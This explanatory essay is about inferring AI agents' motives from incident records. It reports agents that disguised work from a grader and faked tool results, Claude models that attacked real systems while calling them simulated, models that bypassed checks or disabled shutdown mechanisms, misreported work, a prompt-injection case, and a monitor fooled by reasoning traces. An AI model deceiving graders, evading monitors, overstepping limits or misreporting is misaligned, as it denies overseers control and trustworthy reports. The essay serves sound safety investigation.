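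The written sentence may not have steered the work, either. An internal representation of the inspector may have produced both the sentence and the work. Agents also read about the strict grader on the message board, so some may have picked up the idea from their peers and gone along with the project. That matters less for a claim about intent than it might seem, because a belief taken from others can steer an agent as well as one it formed itself.

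Evidence for one stated belief doesn't necessarily support the other reasons given in the traces. Agents often wrote that they were helping their peers, and METR describes some of this as altruism. They did help, sometimes to the detriment of their own task. But OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, so the help may have been a habit that the agents described in flattering terms. One agent with a large remaining budget gave a much more calculating reason for ending its run early to test something for the group: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

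The agents' understanding of the grader was also patchy. They worked hard to disguise their actions but wrote their plans for doing so openly in the traces, where a grader with the full transcript could have read them. METR isn't sure why. One suggestion is that OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning, so the model may have learned that graders ignore it. Whatever the cause, this openness makes it unlikely that the agents wrote their traces to fool the grader.

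It is harder to tell whether the AI systems wanted to fool people. METR and OpenAI report that the traces contained explicit statements about deceiving automated graders but little about evading human reviewers. METR's clearest exceptions include malicious changes with innocuous descriptions. The explicit statements about graders deserve considerable weight, but the scarcity of statements about human reviewers deserves less because hint tests show that a trace can easily leave out something that affected the outcome.

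### Thirty quotations from 1,300 transcripts

Newport also complained that the published excerpts were "carefully curated clips", and readers outside OpenAI did see very little of the reasoning. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim snippets. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and METR paraphrased others. The excerpts came from about 1,300 transcripts.

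Paraphrase loses much of what readers need to judge tone. METR often writes "[Excitement]" in place of the agent's words, so outside readers can't tell whether the original was dramatic or just a programmer's "great, it works". Sometimes the meaning is uncertain too. In one paraphrase, an agent is pleased that it can intercept a command and thinks this may let it pass. METR took the command to be the agent's own submission but warns that the agent may have meant a command from the grader.

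Verbatim quotations can mislead too. METR shortened many of the quotations, which were already cryptic, and put parts of them in bold. An illustration at the start of its report joins quotations from three agents to show a typical path into the attack. The caption explains this, but a hurried reader could mistake them for one agent's train of thought.

METR's error-prone analysis agents had already chosen most of the passages that the investigators read. The finding that the agents under study often knew their behaviour was unintended comes from searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts. METR does say that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

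Even the tool-call log was less reliable than usual, because at least 96 transcripts contained results that agents had faked while testing ways to mislead the grader. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The argument from the false belief is less vulnerable to such problems than a single dramatic quotation would be, because it rests on thousands of messages and on work that many agents did over several days.

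### Recklessness or concealment at Anthropic

Anthropic had to interpret reasoning traces that seemed to excuse its models. In four incidents, Claude models attacked real outside systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July. The company considered these three closer to operational failures than to misconduct, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their traces.

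In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". By then it had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, changed what they saw or wrote, and checked whether they still went ahead. It did this for three of the incidents:

| Model | What its trace called the target | What Anthropic changed | Result |
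|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Added signs that the system was real | At one point, remarks that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment as often as before, about 45% of the time |
| Internal research model | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, or that it was simulated | It backed off in 100% of reruns with the first statement and 0% with the second, against 5.5% with no change |
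| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that belonged to the exercise | Added a notice that access was forbidden | Actions against the target fell from about 69% to 23% |

The words in the research model's trace clearly could steer what followed. Opus 4.7's trace was a good guide to what affected its behavior. The model already treated the company as real, so further proof made no difference, but a sign that it lacked permission did. Its fault was that it hardly ever considered whether it had permission.

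Mythos 5's trace was much less reliable. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. In its trace from the original run, the model clearly did so for about 1 per cent. Its belief that it was in a simulation apparently grew out of what it had already written and done. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88 per cent of answers to follow-up questions. Later in the run, that share fell almost to zero.

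Mythos 5 wasn't entirely pretending to believe it was in a simulation, either. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route in every rerun, though in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do it. An agent indifferent to real harm would presumably have carried on.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, reading evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In all four incidents, it found no attempt to hide evidence of what the models had done and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The traces support this finding because they show the models trying to solve the exercise and contain no plan to cover anything up. The absence of a plan from a trace is weak evidence, but the recorded actions contain no cover-up either. In the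 Hugging Face incident, by contrast, both the traces and the actions showed agents trying to disguise their behavior from a grader.

A model can act without hiding what it does and still misstate what it believes, and the evidence on that is less clear. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning trace, the tools produced "this is real". Their output can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. "Biased reasoning" can therefore mean anything from honest error to something close to self-deception, and the trace can't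 show which applies to Mythos 5.

Anthropic was judging its own product. It has published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the quotations in context, and has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its automated monitors, an AI model that reads transcripts after the event for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have caught Mythos 5. With the reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it took the talk of a simulation as evidence that no real harm was being done. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

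## How to check a claim about an agent's intent

A statement about an agent's motive can mislead readers of an incident report, just as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. To avoid being misled, readers need to know which records can support which kinds of claims, and how much weight to give the agent's own words.

### Matching claims to records

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers studying human-like misbehaviour in AI, such as deception or self-preservation, often claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, and why it behaves that way. Showing why requires changing a suspected cause, such as a line in the prompt or an internal mechanism, and ruling out other explanations. They would treat any claim about intent without such evidence as unsupported.

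The same distinctions work for a single incident:

| Claim | Records that can support it | Records that can't establish it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Action: "The agent deleted the backup folder" | The tool-call log, the affected system's own logs, copies of the files from before and after | The agent's plan, its work report, its after-the-fact explanation, a third-party write-up |
| Outcome: "Nobody lost any data" | A check of the right system after the action, a search for other copies, the people affected | A command that finished without error, a passing test of something else, the agent's assurance |
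| Motive: "The agent wanted to prevent a restoration" | Reruns with a different goal or belief, the same pattern in other tasks, internal activity that changes the behaviour when someone alters it | One tool-call log, a confession, the verbs in a write-up, internal activity that merely accompanies the behaviour |

Even the records in the middle column can be wrong. Agents in the Hugging Face attack faked some of their tool results, so it helps to check an important action against a log that the agent couldn't alter.

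For motive claims, a reasoning trace belongs between the last two columns. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on finding the causes of worrying behaviour, uses traces to come up with possible motives and tests those motives by changing the agent's environment. A trace or a confession can also make a motive more or less likely before anyone runs a test.

### How much a sentence about motive is worth

The weight of a sentence depends on how often an agent with the intent would write it, compared with an agent without the intent. The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison:

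likelihood ratio = P(text | intent) ÷ P(text | no intent)

The odds that the agent had the intent, after reading the text, equal the odds before reading it multiplied by the ratio P(text | intent) / P(text | no intent). P(text | intent) is the probability that the text would appear if the agent had the intent, and P(text | no intent) is the probability that it would appear if the agent did not.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before reading anything the agent wrote, an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that it deleted the backups to prevent a restoration. The investigator then asks an accusing question, and the agent says that this was its motive. Suppose 90 per cent of agents with that motive would admit to it under such questioning, but 60 per cent of agents without it would also say they had it, because the question suggested the answer.

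likelihood ratio = 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

odds afterwards = 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6

probability afterwards = 1 ÷ (1 + 6) ≈ 14%

The apparently damning confession raised the investigator's probability of intent only from 10 to 14 per cent. A different sentence could be much stronger evidence. Suppose the agent had written about preventing a restoration in its reasoning trace, before the deletion and with nothing in the prompt to suggest it. Perhaps 30 per cent of agents with the intent would write this, compared with 3 per cent of those without it. The ratio is 10, so the probability would rise from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. An investigator who ignored all text from the agent would miss this evidence.

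Suppose the investigator skips the text and runs a behavioural test. In a copy of the original environment, the investigator adds a note mentioning a second copy of the backups on another machine, and the agent deletes that copy too. If 80 per cent of agents with the intent would do this and 10 per cent of the others would, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. The test alone raises the probability of intent from 10 to about 47 per cent.

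The result depends heavily on how often agents without the intent would fail the test. If 30 per cent of them would delete the second copy, perhaps because they thought it was more clutter, the ratio falls to 2.7 and the probability to 23 per cent. An investigator can learn this rate only from control runs.

It is tempting to multiply the ratios for the confession and the test, which gives 12 and a probability of 57 per cent. That is correct only if the two are independent, both among agents with the intent and among agents without it. They may not be. Some agents without the intent might slip into playing a saboteur, and the same role could produce both the confession and the second deletion. In an extreme case, every agent without the intent that fails the test also confesses, so 10 per cent of these agents do both, instead of the 6 per cent that independence would predict. If the two are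 still independent among agents with the intent, 72 per cent of those do both:

combined ratio = 0.72 ÷ 0.10 = 7.2

The probability is then 44 per cent, slightly lower than with the test alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating AI misconduct, therefore advises collecting lines of evidence that don't share sources of error. For example, ten news articles that repeat the same confession count as one piece of evidence.

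The starting figure of 10 per cent is also a judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions, a misunderstanding or a quirk of the situation. The essay lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have a harmless or less worrying explanation. Because these examples were chosen to make that point, they justify a low starting figure but don't show what it should be.

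### Rerunning the task without the supposed goal

If a goal drove the behaviour, removing whatever gave the agent that goal should make the behaviour rarer. Aditya and Gerson, who worked together in the MATS research programme, tried this with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model. They asked it to improve a company's email to investors. A legal review among the company's documents revealed that the main client was using the product to spy on an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65 per cent of runs.

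When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the warnings stopped. They then removed possible motives one at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35 per cent, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several motives together. The model had cited many reasons, but the ethical one wasn't the one it cited most often, even though it had the largest effect.

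How often the model sent a warning depended on who received the email. It warned the company's board in 88 per cent of runs, but a regulator in only 23 per cent and landlords in 11 per cent. A model that cared only about ethics would presumably have warned them at more similar rates, so the recipient's financial stake seems to have mattered too. Testing one factor at a time can also miss an effect. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after Aditya and Gerson had removed several stronger motives.

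An investigator who removes an agent's supposed goal and reruns the task should compare the result with many reruns of the unchanged task. Suppose an agent deletes the backups in 20 per cent of runs, including the one under investigation. If the investigator reruns the task once without the goal, the agent will probably leave them alone, even if the goal had nothing to do with the deletion.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in experiments. Researchers who adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves have partly selected for a chance result, so almost any later change will seem to reduce the misbehaviour. If they then remove a threat to replace the model, they may wrongly conclude that the model misbehaved to protect itself. To limit this, Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using randomly chosen models and combinations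 of features.

### Changing what the agent believes

Ward and colleagues' definition of intent suggests changing what the agent thinks its action will achieve and seeing whether its behavior changes. Järviniemi and colleagues included a version of this test in an experiment with 23 models, 11 scenarios and more than 600,000 runs. One of the 12 features they varied was whether a forbidden action would achieve its apparent purpose. This made little difference, which they take as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. But some of the cues were subtle, so the models may not have noticed the change.

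A conflict between the model's goals and those of the humans had a larger effect, particularly in recent Claude models. In one scenario, a user told the model to send an email questioning a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no conflict, but often didn't when there was one. The transcripts show that the models often asked the user for clarification first, so the unsent emails were not necessarily sabotage. Järviniemi and colleagues think the models may have seen a tense situation as a reason to check. The experiment showed that the conflict changed the models' behaviour, but several motives could explain why.

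Reruns can also reveal a cause other than a goal. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction. "It wanted to break into the company" would be a poor description of this behaviour, because the model usually stopped when it had just read the reminder.

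### Looking for the pattern in other tasks

A motive should affect behaviour in more than one situation, and a specific motive should produce specific differences between them. The same essay describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a programming project. The check found many existing errors and blocked the model's work. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning often included remarks about how much work the fixes would be.

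The investigators tested whether the model took shortcuts out of something like laziness. If so, it should have taken fewer when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had mistakenly believed that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about someone else in the same position, but it never did. The investigators then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it knew it had done wrong, it might have chosen a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut, but it didn't.

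They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. The second conclusion is weaker because the model may have suspected a test or failed to understand that a narrow review would protect it.

Checking whether a behavior recurs in different settings also helps establish how far a problem extends. Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles, and prompting it not to had little effect, but the cheating largely disappeared when the model played against a human. According to the essay, it would have been more worrying if the cheating had continued.

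This general approach is older than today's agents. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), from researchers at DeepMind, used it on simple agents moving around small grids.

### Examining internal activity

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect deception. Gupta and colleagues tested two such probes on honest material that resembled deception, including examples where the model was being sarcastic, playing a game that required wrong answers, or translating someone else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these examples as deceptive. In an investigation, they might also flag an agent that had only quoted a suspicious email.

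A probe's signal is better evidence of what causes a behaviour if altering the internal activity also changes that behaviour. Gupta and colleagues give the example of Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found an internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing but kept about the same general abilities. Researchers at OpenAI warn that the internal features that differ most between a well-behaved model and a misbehaving one do not necessarily cause the misbehaviour.

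### Applying the tests to the full disk

For the deleted backups, three changes to the task would produce a different pattern for each of the main explanations. The table gives what an investigator should expect:

| Change to the task | It wanted free space | It wanted to clear out old files | It wanted to prevent a restoration | It habitually deletes the largest folder from a full disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
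| The disk is half empty, and the user asks only for a list of folders | Deletes nothing | May delete the backups | May delete the backups | Deletes nothing |
| The backup folder is really on another disk, so deleting it frees no space on the full one | Leaves the backups alone | Deletes the backups | Deletes the backups | Deletes the backups |
| A note mentions a second copy of the backups elsewhere | Deletes the backups, perhaps more readily | Deletes the backups | Tries to delete both copies, or neither | Deletes the backups |

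These are differences in rates, so each version needs many runs. They also depend on the agent noticing the change and drawing the obvious conclusion from it. A note about a second copy could have side effects, such as making the agent suspect a test. An agent with two motives would produce a mixture of the patterns.

An investigator with access to the model's internals could look for activity, just before the deletion, that relates to restoring files, then suppress it and see whether the agent still deletes the folder. If it does, the deletion probably didn't depend on that activity, although another mechanism might have taken over when the activity was suppressed.

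### The case for motive language

Even after such tests, some people would object to saying that an agent "wanted" anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of such language. It is much quicker to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a good move than by tracing its circuits or studying its program. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. One treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. Dennett thought that if these predictions are reliable, nothing more is needed to say that the computer wants to win.

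The misalignment essay similarly defines motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour in many contexts. Researchers at Anthropic apply a related standard. Because the true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, they judge an explanation by how well it predicts the effects of editing the prompt. By this standard, "it wanted to prevent a restoration" is a good explanation if it correctly predicts the agent's interest in the second copy.

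One objection to the language of intent is that people start using it long before they have tested any prediction. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s, when researchers read too much into suggestive anecdotes. It also criticizes researchers' use of "scheming" for very different things: models that cause harm on instruction, models that do so in pursuit of a vaguely stated goal, and models that do so with no prompting at all. A reader who sees the word may assume the worst of these.

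In one case from the essay, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Models with a strong desire to survive would be expected to show some resistance even then, so the intentional stance, properly used, counted against self-preservation as the motive.

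An agent may also sometimes have no single motive. The essay raises the possibility that one part of a model drives an action while another part represents disapproval of it. If so, asking what the agent really wanted would assume that the system is more unified than it is.

Refusing to use motive language has drawbacks too. METR found that an analysis agent failed to describe a malicious and deceptive change as such. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused and trying to make the system faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them may be enough. If it meant to escape the monitoring, it may look for a way around the filter. A report that describes only the deletion doesn't help readers decide whether the filter is enough.

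*Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches public sources for incidents and instructs its AI classifier to assume an ordinary error when it is uncertain. This prevents many false alarms, but it would also miss a competent saboteur, who would choose actions that look like ordinary errors. The paper predicts that incompetence will become a less convincing explanation as models improve.

Gupta and colleagues would keep words such as "deception" as long as each study defines them in a way others can check. A study might define deception as making false statements that increase the model's reward when it has access to the correct information. They also accept that people may need to act before the cause is known, and that calls for more evidence have delayed regulation of harmful products such as tobacco. An unexplained deletion can justify closer monitoring, as long as nobody describes it as proven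 sabotage.

### Writing an account that others can check

Investigators of aviation accidents look for a chain of causes instead of a single culprit. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach and sort causes into three kinds:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. Training might have rewarded quick fixes over careful ones.
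- Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. The user might not have said which files mattered, or might have let the agent delete anything.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The agent might have overlooked that emptying the cache would be enough.

The three examples are for the full disk, and all could be true at once. "Cognitive" here describes flaws in what the agent does and doesn't imply a human-like mind. The framework helps check claims about motive because it makes an investigator consider causes outside the agent before settling on one inside it.

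Ezell and colleagues also describe which records help identify which causes. User prompts and the material an agent read help identify contextual factors, and change logs help identify system factors. Reasoning traces, the model's outputs and actions, and details such as timestamps are relevant to all three kinds of cause. Without these records, investigators may be unable to determine the cause. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

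They recommend that incident reports give the exact model and version, settings such as the temperature, basic facts about the tools, and activity logs with private details removed. Developers should keep the full logs for investigators. They also want developers to keep, with each tool call, a description of what the agent was probably trying to achieve. This recommendation needs care because the description is a claim about motive, and a later reader could easily mistake it for part of the record.

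The simplest protection is to keep observations and inferences apart and to link each observation to the log. An account of the full disk could have these entries:

- **Observed (line 4):** The agent deleted `/data/backup`.
- **Observed (lines 1 and 6):** Disk usage fell from 96 to 54 per cent.
- **Inferred, not tested:** The agent chose this folder because it was the largest.
- **Would count against the inference:** The agent also deletes the folder when a smaller one is the obvious way to free space.
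- **Not known:** Whether copies of the backups exist elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues recommend something similar for agents' own work reports. For the plugin that hung, they suggest the agent should have reported a successful test with a stand-in program and added that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". The user would then have known what to test next.

An account should also disclose any AI drafting. A general notice that the writer "used AI" is of little help, because it could mean that a model corrected the spelling or that it turned notes into paragraphs, and only the second could introduce a motive. A useful disclosure would name the model, describe its input and task, and identify the claims that a person checked against the records. This would have helped readers of the ROME report interpret the word "instrumental".

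Disclosing the use of AI matters for analysis as well as prose. Anthropic's first search for incidents used an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic has explained this, so readers know why the first count was too low. The company also says that it couldn't check all the judgements the AI graders made in its later assessment, and that it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate.

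Investigators can't run any of the tests of motive if the records are gone. According to the misalignment essay, reproducing an incident requires at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live websites or other outside services, though a model could simulate their responses. Ezell and colleagues add that investigators need access to the same version of the model. They note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default at the time, and that it had agreements with some customers to store nothing. Privacy is a good reason for such limits, but they may make it impossible to rerun an incident discovered two months later.

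### What an automated checker can judge

More than a third of the everyday coding reports that Yang and colleagues examined contained an unfaithful claim, but few people have time to check every sentence of a report against a long log. The team built FaithDetector to help. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find the checkable claims in a work report, compare them with the records from before the report, and return a verdict with the relevant evidence. Its instructions draw on the types of error the team had found in earlier reports.

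They ran it on 419 reports and scored it on 2,356 claims from 409 of them, with these results for the unfaithful claims:

| | FaithDetector | GPT-6 Astra with a one-sentence request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| F1 | 88.9% | 67.9% |

F1 combines the first two figures into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

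FaithDetector's F1 was 97.2 per cent for faithful claims. Its macro-F1, the average of its two F1 scores, was 93.06 per cent, compared with 80.42 per cent for the simple request. In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this error, which the simple request missed.

This result is much better than the near-chance agreement between model and human that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, although the two studies used different models, claims and standards. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. It was also sometimes too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because no one had checked for the file afterwards, even though the installation normally creates it. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the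 detector, and that training agents against an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

FaithDetector judges the claims a report makes, so a report that leaves out a deletion could still pass if every sentence in it is correct. Rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims might encourage such omissions. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing evaluators on three reports on the same work: one overstated, one faithful, and one so hedged that it hides real progress.

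The checker also can't judge why an agent acted. None of the eleven types of error behind its instructions concerns the agent's motives. The closest is an unsupported causal explanation, but that covers technical causes, such as why a program produced no sound. If an agent wrote "I deleted the backups because they were the largest item", a checker could confirm the deletion and the folder's size, but not that the size was the agent's reason. Yang and colleagues didn't score claims that couldn't be settled from the records, so the 93 per cent figure wouldn't cover a claim like this one even if it had appeared in their sample.
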